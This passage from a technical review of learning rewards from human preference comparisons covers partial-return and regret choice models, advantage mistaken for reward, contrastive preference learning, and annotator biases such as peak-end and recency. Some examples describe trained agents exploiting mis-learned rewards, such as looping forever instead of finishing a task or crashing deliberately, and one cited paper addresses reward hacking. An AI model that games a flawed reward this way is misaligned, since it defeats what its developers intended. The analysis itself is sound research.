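Shirali and colleagues offer a more principled defence of averaging. Comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule for combining rewards should rank options the same way whatever the constants are. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums do this. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off person fails, for example, because adding 10 to one person's rewards can change who is worst off. But they take the units of each person's rewards as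 given. If one person's rewards could also be multiplied by 5, that could change how averaging ranks the options. Averaging also requires choosing equal weights, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

One could count only each person's ranking, without comparing how strongly different people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score does this when people always choose the option they prefer. An option's Borda score is the share of options that a person ranks below it, averaged over people. Everyone's ranking then has the same influence, so a student who can't afford college without the Pell Grant counts no more than one who finds the information mildly boring. That is also a judgement about whose interests matter, although it doesn't require anyone to measure them. It also avoids catering to the people with the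 most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. However, people can still gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule.

If a system can give different people different answers, it has less need to weigh their preferences against one another. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single policy that responds to users' known group memberships, using only one comparison per user. They tested it on comparisons simulated from human ratings of four coffees. The best policy for the worst-served group would have given it 1.08 times the average utility it received, compared with 1.28 times under a method that ignored groups. This ratio approaches 1 when nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to choose it. When membership reveals nothing about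 preferences, the worst case is no better than Gölz and colleagues' limit.

Coffee is an easy case for personalisation because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. In those cases, the developer still has to decide how much each person's preference should count.

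## Do people judge behaviour by its rewards or by the quality of its decisions?

So far, people have mostly compared whole answers, but a segment of behaviour usually stops partway through a task, so part of its value depends on where it leaves the agent. Partial return, the sum of a segment's rewards that Christiano and colleagues put into the Bradley–Terry formula, leaves out that part. If people take it into account, the function a developer learns from their choices is not a reward, though the developer will use it as one.

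### Two ways to score a segment

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed replacing partial return with regret. Their regret preference model needs two more quantities. V*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves optimally from then on. The difference between them is the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A segment's regret adds up what its actions cost:

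regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = −Σ A*(s, a)

P(segment 1 beats segment 2) = σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1)

If every action has a predictable result, the values of the states in between cancel out, which leaves

regret = V*(start) − [Σ r + V*(end)]

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Suppose the agent starts 5 steps from the goal. In one segment it walks two steps towards the goal, and in another it walks two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people choose each one half the time. The walk towards the goal ends 3 steps from it and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The walk away ends 7 steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model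 predicts that people choose the walk towards the goal 98% of the time.

The models can also predict opposite choices. Suppose one clip stops just before a car hits a wall, and another shows a car avoiding the same crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer it, but it also has the higher regret, so the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

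The two models agree exactly when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The start values then cancel, and there is no reward to earn after the end. These conditions hold for a language model that answers a single question, but not for one that answers in the middle of a conversation.

When outcomes depend on chance, the models differ even for complete episodes. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is the right decision and has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses. The safe option has a regret of 0.5. Under the regret model, people prefer a gamble that lost to the safe option 62% of the time, whereas under the partial return model they hardly ever do. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending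 on their training and how the question is asked.

The same gamble shows why Knox and colleagues would like people to judge by regret. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the safe option would be the right decision. But someone who always chose the higher partial return would answer every comparison the same way in both cases, so no amount of data could reveal which decision to make. Logistic noise would help only in principle, because people would choose the safe option over a winning gamble about 12 times in 100,000 if the prize were 9 and 2 times in 100,000 if it were 11. If people judge by regret, the two prizes lead to opposite choices. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, unlimited comparisons of all segments determine a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. This result isn't evidence that people do judge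 by regret.

### How people judged a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each move loses 1 point, or 2 on brick, while coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, learned these rewards as dollar amounts and drove the van in practice games. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The other 50 gave 1,812 answers.

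The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models predict opposite choices. When they fitted the partial return model to their first batch of answers, the learned rewards always produced policies that did worse than moving at random. They then collected a second batch solely to help that model. In some of the new pairs, only one segment ended the game, and in others both did, but at different moments.

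To see which model fits people's choices better, the researchers gave each model the true rewards, fitted only its scale, and tested it on held-out answers. They also tried a model with separate weights for the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. The last column below converts the loss into the probability that each model typically gave to people's actual answers.

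| Choice model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret fits better than partial return, but neither predicts individual answers well. Regret's advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, since the researchers sought out pairs on which the models disagree. Allowing for a fixed rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not change the fit.

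The separate weights show where regret falls short. If we set the weight on partial return to 1, the end state had a weight of 0.94 and the start state −0.53. Regret requires 1 and −1, while partial return requires 0 and 0. People therefore took almost full account of where a segment ended, but made only about half the allowance for where it began. (None of these models gives extra weight to a segment's most intense or final moments.)

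The researchers also trained policies on the rewards they learned from these answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the other model did. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies still earned more in almost every case. The choice of model therefore mattered little in this game, given enough answers and the right pairs.

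The regret model is much harder to use. Computing a segment's regret requires knowing the best possible behaviour under the reward being learned, and that behaviour changes whenever the reward does. Knox and colleagues approximated it with a set of policies prepared in advance, for a reward that was a weighted sum of six features. They found the method slower than fitting partial returns, and its loss fluctuated during training.

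### When a developer mistakes advantage for reward

Most developers use the partial return formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what they learn if people actually judge by regret. Both choice models have the form

P(segment 1 beats segment 2) = σ(Σ g over segment 1 − Σ g over segment 2)

where g gives a number to each step. Fitting this formula finds whatever g explains people's choices. If they judge by partial return, g is the reward r. If they judge by regret, g is the optimal advantage A*. The developer can't tell which from the formula, so they call g a reward and train a policy to maximise its sum.

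If g equals A* exactly, treating it as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a policy collects the maximum total of 0 only if it always takes the best action. Training may even be easier, because each action's score immediately shows whether it was a mistake. In simulations with 100 grid tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with a learned g than with the true reward. But the training is unnecessary, since an agent could take the action with the highest g in each state.

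Maximising the sum of g can fail when the best action doesn't score exactly 0. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine whether a constant has been added to g at every step, and the same is true of a reward. In the task where each step costs 1 point, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the learned g is too high by 1.5. A step towards the goal then scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so walking back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. An agent that maximises the sum without discounting will do this forever and never reach the goal. If g were too high by only 0.5, each round trip would lose a point and the agent would go straight to the goal.

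An error in the other direction is harmful when the agent should keep going. Suppose a robot should patrol indefinitely, with a reward of 0 per step, and can end the task only by crashing, with a reward of -50. If g is too low by 0.1 at every step, the total for patrolling forever falls without limit, so the robot does best under g by crashing immediately.

In general, whether the trained agent finishes the task depends on the highest total of g over any loop, meaning a segment that returns to the state where it began. If that total is positive, the agent never finishes, and if it is negative, the agent always finishes, whether or not it should. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs in which all the choices followed the regret model. In 1,005 runs, training on g as a reward performed the same as taking the action with the highest g. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the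 highest loop total correctly predicted which method would do better.

Segments that end the task early can determine the constant. Suppose one segment reaches the goal in one step, and the developer pads it with two blank steps that score 0 by definition. Another segment takes three perfect steps without reaching the goal. Both have a regret of 0, so people choose each half the time. If the learned g is too high by c at every real step, the segments score c and 3c, and the fit can match the even split only if c is 0. Adding padded segments to the simulated data moved the best action's score closer to 0, especially with more data, but the score didn't reach exactly 0. The second batch of the 2022 study included such segments, and the partial return model learned a usable reward only after the researchers added that batch.

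A developer could instead subtract the highest g in each state, so that the best action always scores 0. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it can change which policy is optimal if people judge by partial return. Padded segments are useful whichever way people judge.

This may explain why the partial return formula works well in practice even though it describes people poorly. Knox and colleagues warn against trusting the formula for that reason, since the errors often make agents seek or avoid the end of a task. An action's advantage also depends on how the environment responds to it, so an advantage learned in one environment can mislead in another.

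They reinterpret the training of chatbots in the same way. Developers typically fit a score to single answers, then train the system to maximise each answer's score without regard to the rest of the conversation. If the score is a reward, this is short-sighted, because a clarifying question might earn little reward now but lead to much more later. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the value of later turns, so maximising it one answer at a time is correct. The computation is the same under both interpretations. But this justification holds only if annotators consider where an answer will lead. If they mark down every clarifying question for not answering, the score will leave out the value of later turns, even if the developer calls it an advantage.

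### Learning a policy without learning a reward

If people's choices reveal advantages, a developer can go straight from choices to a policy. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that the best policy maximises reward plus α times its own randomness, or entropy. The optimal advantage and the optimal policy π* then determine each other:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

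Substituting this into the regret model gives, without discounting,

P(segment 1 beats segment 2) = σ(α Σ log π(a | s) over segment 1 − α Σ log π(a | s) over segment 2)

Training makes the policy more likely to take actions from the segments people chose and less likely to take actions from the segments they rejected. It doesn't require a reward model, reinforcement learning or an estimate of V*. It also avoids the undetermined constant, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version in which π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) replaces π(a | s). This version is DPO when the segments being compared are single answers to the same prompt.

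Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal policy if people judge by this kind of regret and the data are unlimited. With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the method matched approaches based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. These experiments didn't test how people judge.

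Adding randomness to the objective makes the choice model slightly odd. If a state offers two equally good actions, the optimal policy takes each half the time, so both have an advantage of α log 0.5 instead of 0. Suppose one segment has five perfect steps that each had one equally good alternative, and another has five perfect steps that had none. With α equal to 1, the model predicts odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the second segment, although neither contains a mistake. With α equal to 0.1, the odds are only 1.4 to 1, so a small α makes the effect mostly harmless.

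### Must people know the best behaviour?

Regret measures the distance from optimal behaviour, so an obvious objection is that people may not know what optimal behaviour is. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, make this objection and propose an intermediate model. It gives each segment the score

Σ r over all steps but the last + Q_agent(last state, last action)

where Q_agent is the total reward that the agent would go on to earn, starting with its last action, if it kept behaving as it does now. (The formula omits discounting.) People only have to predict how the agent they are watching will continue, and the model allows their predictions to be off by a limited amount.

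The intermediate model's predictions can differ sharply from the regret model's. In the task where each step loses the agent 1 point, suppose two segments start in the same place and contain the same rewards. The first ends 3 steps from the goal by a shortcut the agent never takes, or 9 steps by its usual route. The second ends 5 steps from the goal by the usual route, with no shortcut nearby. People choose the first segment 88% of the time under the regret model, but only 2% of the time under the intermediate model.

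The intermediate model ignores where a segment starts. Suppose one segment starts 2 steps from the goal and moves one step away, while another starts 8 steps from the goal and moves one step closer. If the agent usually heads for the goal, the intermediate model predicts that people will prefer the first segment, because it ends closer to the goal. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the second, because its step is a good one. The weights that Knox and colleagues fitted in 2022 imply a nearly even split, with 55% choosing the first segment. People in that study therefore seem to lie between the two models. Knox and colleagues also tried a model that ignored the start state but assumed optimal behaviour after the segment. The rewards learned with it were never better than those learned with the regret model.

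Assmus and colleagues use their model in a training method that also works without a reward model. Several evaluators compare each pair of segments, and the method applies the inverse of the logistic function to the share who choose one segment to estimate the difference in score. It uses these differences to improve the policy, then collects new comparisons because Q_agent changes when the agent does. The method did better than three others in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, and its lead was larger on longer tasks. These results support the training method, but they are not a test of how people judge segments.

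The 2022 study partly addresses the objection. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery game so that bad moves would be easy to spot but the best route usually hard to work out, and regret still predicted choices better than partial return. People can evidently judge by something close to regret without working out the optimal policy. But the game is a favourable case, because the grid is small and the players have just learned its rules. If somebody doesn't know about a shortcut, an agent walking towards it will seem to them to be walking away from the goal. The learned function will then penalise the shortcut, because it combines what the person wants with their mistaken beliefs about how to get it.

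People don't need this knowledge to judge partial return, but without it they often can't tell much from a short segment. In chess, where the only reward comes at the end, two clips from the middle of a game both have a partial return of 0, so a person who judged strictly by partial return would have no reason to choose either, however badly one side was playing. For evaluators who lack expertise, it is better to show complete episodes that start from the same state. Without chance events, the two models then predict the same choices, and evaluators only have to judge the results. This takes longer, since a complete episode may last hours and yields only one answer.

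### Teaching people to fit the model

A developer can also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues ran experiments with a similar delivery game. They taught all participants the same rewards and varied only how participants turned those rewards into choices.

They tried three interventions. The simplest displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside it. This shows how far people can be influenced, but it requires knowing the true reward. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to choose, and a follow-up then moved them to a different game with a spaceship. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which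 path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Closer to the target? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Displayed numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
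| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Showing people the numbers and training them both had statistically significant effects on their choices in the original game. The new wording had a small effect that was significant only for partial return. Training in regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game was too tiring, and participants did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people in the spaceship game fitted the regret model better than people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

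Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random location, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested a third choice model, change in expected return, which scores a segment by its partial return plus the value of its end state minus that of its start state. This score equals regret with the sign reversed, except that it also counts luck when there are chance events. To encourage people to judge this way, they asked ten participants "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The participants' choices moved significantly towards regret but not towards change in expected return. Small changes in wording can evidently affect how people judge, but not always in the way a developer wants.

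These results are less certain than their p-values suggest. The tests treat each answer as an independent observation, even though most conditions had only nine or ten participants, who each gave many answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also assessed the learned rewards by looking at performance curves, without a significance test. Overlapping teams ran these experiments and the 2022 study, all on grid games whose rewards they taught to the participants. The experiments don't show how people judge a robot's movements or a long conversation when nobody has told them what to value.

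A closer fit to the choice model doesn't guarantee a better learned reward. People trained to judge by partial return followed that model more closely, but their answers led to worse policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to determine the reward, since people who judge only by what happens within a short segment reveal little about what should happen after it. They suggest that developers could collect judgements based on partial return and others based on regret. The two can differ, since someone judging by partial return would prefer a winning lottery ticket to a losing one, while someone judging by regret would consider buying either a mistake.

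## Do peaks, endings and short-sightedness distort judgements of behaviour?

Partial return and regret both give a lost point the same weight whether it comes in the first second of a clip or the last. But people may not remember a clip so evenly. Psychologists have found that memories of an experience depend heavily on its most intense moment and its ending, and very little on how long it lasted. If annotators judge clips this way, a reward model that adds up rewards over the steps can credit or blame the wrong states.

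### Peaks, endings and duration in psychology

The best-known experiment is from *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). In one trial, 32 students held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the other, they held their other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 students chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter trial plus another 30 seconds of milder pain. Anyone choosing the trial with less total pain would have picked the shorter one.

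The peak-end rule is one explanation for this choice. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (Mitsokapas and Harris, 2021) describes the rule as a weighted average of the most intense moment and the final part of an experience. Both trials had the same peak, and the longer one had a milder end. The rule also implies duration neglect, which means that the length of an experience has little effect on how people remember it. However, a simpler explanation fits the result equally well. The extra 30 seconds lowered the average pain, so people who judged each trial by its average pain would also have preferred the longer one.

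*All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a later meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, didn't find that peaks and endings matter more than the average. Peak and end together had a correlation of 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, about as strong as the average's, while duration had almost no effect. These results are less worrying for reward learning than those of the cold-water experiment. When two clips are the same length, the one with the higher average reward also has the higher total, so someone who judges by the average fits the partial return formula with a different scale. Peaks and endings cause problems only when they favour a different clip from the average.

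### Scoring a segment by each rule

Suppose a segment has T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T. The psychological findings then suggest these scores:

peak-end score = (r_peak + r_T) / 2

average score = (r₁ + … + r_T) / T

recency score = Σ w_t · r_t, where the weight w_t rises with t

Here r_peak is the reward furthest from zero. The average is the simplest score that ignores duration, and the recency score describes someone who remembers the later steps best.

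Suppose segment A has rewards of −4, −4 and 0 over three steps, and segment B has −4, 0 and −1. In the table, people choose between them with logistic probabilities, and the recency score gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | People choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −8 | −5 | 5% |
| Average | −2.67 | −1.67 | 27% |
| Recency | −6.84 | −4.24 | 7% |
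| Peak-end | −2 | −2.5 | 62% |

Only the peak-end rule favours A. Both segments have a peak of −4, but A ends at 0 and B ends at −1. Recency would also favour A, but only if each step had less than a quarter of the next step's weight.

Suppose people follow the peak-end rule and a developer fits partial returns to this pair. Each segment contains the −4 state and the 0 state once, so those cancel, and the segments then differ only in that A has a second −4 state where B has a −1 state. To match the 62%, the developer must score the −4 state 0.5 above the −1 state, although its true reward is 3 lower. An agent trained on these scores would choose the −4 state over the −1 state.

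Other comparisons would correct much of this error. If we take all 27 three-step sequences of these states and fit a sum of state rewards to their peak-end scores by least squares, the −4 state scores 1.17 below the −1 state, which scores 0.22 below the 0 state. The order is now right, but the penalty for the −4 state is about six times that for the −1 state instead of four times, because a mild penalty often goes unnoticed when the same segment contains something worse.

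Duration neglect matters when clips differ in length. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The clips lasted up to 200 steps, but some were shorter because the robot had failed. Suppose staying upright is worth 1 per step, and people compare a clip of 40 upright steps with one of 200. Someone who judges by the average chooses each clip half the time, because both average 1 per step. A partial return model, which assumes that people compare total reward, can match those choices only by scoring an upright step as 0, so the learned reward gives the robot no incentive to stay up. Attention to endings would help, because the short clip ends when the robot falls.

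### When the order of events evens out

Remembering some steps of a segment more strongly than others does little harm to the learned rewards if each kind of state is equally likely at every step. Suppose a person gives the three steps of a segment weights of ¼, ½ and 1. If the states come in random order, each has an average weight of 7/12, or about 0.58. A least-squares fit then multiplies every reward by about 0.58, which changes only the scale.

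The Bradley–Terry fit also ranks the states correctly if each step is drawn independently from the same mix of states and each kind of state has its own score. Under both the recency and peak-end rules, replacing a state with a better one never makes a segment less likely to win, and sometimes makes it more likely. Segments that contain the better state therefore win more often on average. The best fit has to match these extra wins, which it can do only by giving the better state a higher score.

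This argument fails when some states usually come early in a clip and others, such as goals, come late. Suppose a robot can cross a flower bed worth −6 to reach a goal worth 4, and every other state is worth 0. The robot should stay where it is. But suppose the flower bed appears only in the first step of a three-step clip and the goal only in the last. If the person judging the clips weights the steps by ¼, ½ and 1, the learned scores are −1.5 for the flower bed and 4 for the goal, so the robot crosses the flower bed for an apparent gain of 2.5. These scores match the person's choices exactly, so testing them on more clips of the same kind would not reveal the error.

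If the developer knew the weights, putting them into the formula would recover the true rewards of −6 and 4. But if the developer guessed wrong and the person in fact weighed all steps equally, the same correction would cause the opposite error. It would give the flower bed a score of −24, and the robot would avoid the flower bed even for a goal worth 20.

It is safer to vary where clips start and stop, so that the flower bed and the goal each appear at every position. If each position is equally likely, the scores would be roughly −3.5 and 2.3, and the robot would stay where it is. This doesn't require knowing the weights, but the recording has to continue after the robot reaches the goal.

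### A simulated teacher who forgets the beginning

Researchers have mostly studied recency by simulating it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for learning from comparisons of simulated robots' behaviour, in which programs play the part of human teachers. One of these programs, the "myopic" teacher, always prefers the segment with the higher value of

Σ 0.9^(T − t) · r_t

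so the last step has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and so on. The name is slightly misleading. In reinforcement learning, short-sighted usually describes someone who gives less weight to later rewards, whereas this teacher gives less weight to earlier ones.

Segments had 50 steps in two walking tasks and 25 in two robot-arm tasks. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry almost two thirds of the total weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the weight of the last. A state that appeared only in the last step would have about five times the average weight.

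How often this teacher agrees with one who weighs all steps equally depends on how much rewards vary within a segment. If the rewards at different steps were independent and normally distributed, the two would agree on 71% of pairs of 50-step segments and 80% of pairs of 25-step segments. If the reward were constant within each segment, they would always agree. A walking robot is closer to the second case, since one moment of a steady walk is much like the next.

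Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with ten runs each. Both did fairly well with teachers whose answers were correct, but often did badly with a teacher who followed the Bradley–Terry model and with one who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The researchers plotted the results for the myopic teacher but gave no numbers and didn't single it out as a problem. Even a good result would be weak evidence about goals that come late, because walking has no such goal and a segment can start at any point in an episode.

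Later researchers have reused the myopic teacher, including in *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences. These simulations test what would happen if people forgot the beginning of a clip at this rate. Nobody derived the figure of 0.9 from the choices of people watching robots, and Lee and colleagues caution that their teachers may not model real behaviour exactly.

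### What people's choices between segments show

Much of the evidence for these effects comes from people recalling their own pain or pleasure, which differs from comparing two short videos of a robot. Some methods use the peak-end rule without testing it. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) ask people to label their emotions in recordings of games they have played, but only around predicted turning points. The method fills in the other labels automatically. In a study with 25 participants, this reduced their mental and physical workload without lowering the quality of the labels. Labelling only the turning points would also work if emotions changed smoothly between them, so the result isn't strong evidence for the peak-end rule.

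Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's behaviour. One of their hypotheses, based on the peak-end rule, is that the robot seems to keep improving up to some point, then keep getting worse until the person steps in. But people step in because things are going badly, so a recording that stops there will usually end badly. We can't infer from this pattern how much weight people would give that ending if they compared the whole recording with another.

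There is little direct evidence from comparisons of segments. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues found that where a segment starts and ends affects people's choices, in addition to the effect of its partial return. This is better explained by people thinking about what comes next than by a bias towards endings. A step towards the goal can have the same reward as a step away from it, so no rule that only reweights a segment's rewards can explain a preference for walking towards the goal.

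In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour with each segment's total reward displayed above it. On some pairs, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They evidently didn't judge by partial return alone. But a segment can look clumsy because of one awkward moment or because of the whole movement, so we can't tell from these choices whether the volunteers gave peaks extra weight.

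*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) provides the most suggestive evidence. It describes a reward model trained to learn how much each step contributed to a choice. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the learned weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. We would expect this if people remember striking moments, but the robot's prospects also change most at these moments, so someone who judged by regret would care about them too. The labels also came from the researchers themselves, who know far more about robots than most annotators.

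None of these studies tested whether a peak-end or recency rule predicts people's choices better than partial return or regret. People may well have such biases when they compare clips, but we don't know how strong they are, or whether they persist when the clips last only a few seconds.

### Changing how people watch

The simplest remedy is to let people watch again. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, showed two videos side by side, looped them endlessly and set no time limit. They reasoned that showing both at once would stop the order of the videos from affecting judgements, and hoped that replaying them would partly offset the peak-end effect. They didn't test whether replaying had this effect. Looping should help most with recency, because the beginning follows straight after the end. It helps less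 with peaks, since a crash remains the most striking moment however often someone watches it.

People may also vote before they have seen the whole clip. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, unlocks the voting buttons only after ten seconds, so that the clip plays in full at least once before an annotator can vote. Annotators may still give some parts of the clip more weight than others.

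People have less to forget when segments are shorter. If each segment is a single step, every rule ranks the segments in the same order. With ten steps of independent rewards, the myopic teacher would agree with an even-handed one on 91% of pairs, compared with 71% for 50 steps. But people also need to see enough to judge. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that 50 steps were too few to assess the robot's behaviour in Hopper. It used a limit of 200 steps because much longer clips make it harder to learn a reward.

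Short segments also bring back the problem that segments can leave the agent in different states. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore uses complete episodes with the same start and end, which avoids the problem if nothing depends on chance. But each answer must then be divided among many more steps, and memory can distort the answer more when clips are long. Developers worried about both end states and memory could show complete episodes as static pictures, such as paths drawn on a map. Bewley and Lecue point out that the peak-end rule applies to experiences that unfold over time, as a video does.

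Instructing participants takes less effort than any of these. In the study for *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), participants compared clips of a moving cart that had to keep a pole balanced. The researchers told them that a pole that balances and then falls is better than one that barely moves. Someone who looked only at the last frame might call these clips equally bad, so the instruction directs attention to the middle of the clip. Such instructions can address only mistakes that the developer foresees, and the study did not measure their effect on people's choices.

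### Giving the reward model a memory

Instead of changing how people judge, a developer can fit a reward that depends on what has already happened. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, use a neural network that carries a summary of the past, h, from step to step. The total is

G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_(t+1))

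where h changes after every state and action. The summary can hold a fact about the task or something about the person's state of mind. In one of their tasks, a treasure is worth something only to an agent that has already collected a key. If the reward model sees only the agent's present position, it can't tell whether the agent has the key. In simulations, agents trained with these models did as well as agents that could see the missing information, and sometimes better. The labels were simulated totals for whole episodes, so the experiments tested the memory but not a model of human choice.

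A memory can also reproduce a bias. Suppose h stores the peak so far, and each step's reward is the change it makes to the peak-end score so far. The model then assigns segment A rewards of −4, 0 and 2, which add up to its peak-end score of −2. It assigns segment B rewards of −4, 2 and −0.5, which add up to −2.5. The model now predicts people's choices perfectly, but the second −4 in segment A adds no penalty, because it changes neither the peak nor the latest reward. An agent trained on this reward gains nothing by ending a bad situation sooner, as long as it ends well.

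Kim and colleagues give their model learned time weights as well as a memory. The probability that people choose segment 1 is

σ(Σ w_t · r̂_t over segment 1 − Σ w_t · r̂_t over segment 2)

where the reward r̂_t depends on everything up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole segment. The weights within a segment add up to 1, so its score is a weighted average. After fitting, the agent trains on r̂_t alone, which treats the weights as a fact about how people judged the clip and not about what they want.

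To test the model, they labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per task and trained agents on the learned rewards. The table gives average scores over eight runs, along with the scores of agents trained on the tasks' own rewards. The first two rows use a scale on which 100 is expert performance, and the last gives success rates as percentages.

| Tasks | Task's own reward | Plain sum | Memory only | Memory and weights |
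|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The full model had the best average in every group of tasks, by a wide margin in the maze. But it differs from the others in its network design as well as its weights. It also did well when the choices were made by a program that added up true rewards and had no memory effects. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history gives the agent a more helpful reward to learn from, which could also explain some of the gain with human labels.

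Comparisons may also fail to separate a learned weight from the score it multiplies, and more comparisons of the same kind won't help. Suppose a clip contains one flip, and everything else in it scores 0. People's choices then determine only the product of the flip's weight and its score, so a weight of 0.5 and a score of −2 explain the choices just as well as a weight of 0.1 and a score of −10. The agent trains on the score alone, so it may risk a flip to save a few seconds if the score is −2, and may not if the score is −10.

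*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses attention in nearly the opposite way. It assigns more of the credit for a choice to the states that the person probably attended to, so attention shapes the reward itself. This makes sense if people look at a flip because flips matter. If they remember it only because it came last, the method rewards or punishes the wrong thing. The choices may be identical either way, so a developer needs a reason beyond the choices themselves to treat a striking moment as important or merely memorable.

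## Can the comparison data reveal that the choice model is wrong?

People's choices can contradict some parts of a choice model even when they can't show why a striking moment influenced them. The Bradley–Terry model makes an exact prediction about any three options, which a developer can check if people compare all three pairs often enough.

### Conditions on three options

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B equal r(A) − r(B). Score differences add up along a chain, so for any three options

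log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) = log-odds(A over C)

This is the earlier condition that the odds around a loop multiply to 1, written as a sum of log-odds. In the example where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 55%, the left side is 2.60 and the right side is 0.20.

Two looser conditions help a developer work out which assumption failed. Both apply when A beats B, and B beats C, at least half the time.

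| Condition | What it requires | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least half the time | Any ranking that agrees with every majority |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and as often as B beats C | Any model with one score per option and an increasing link |
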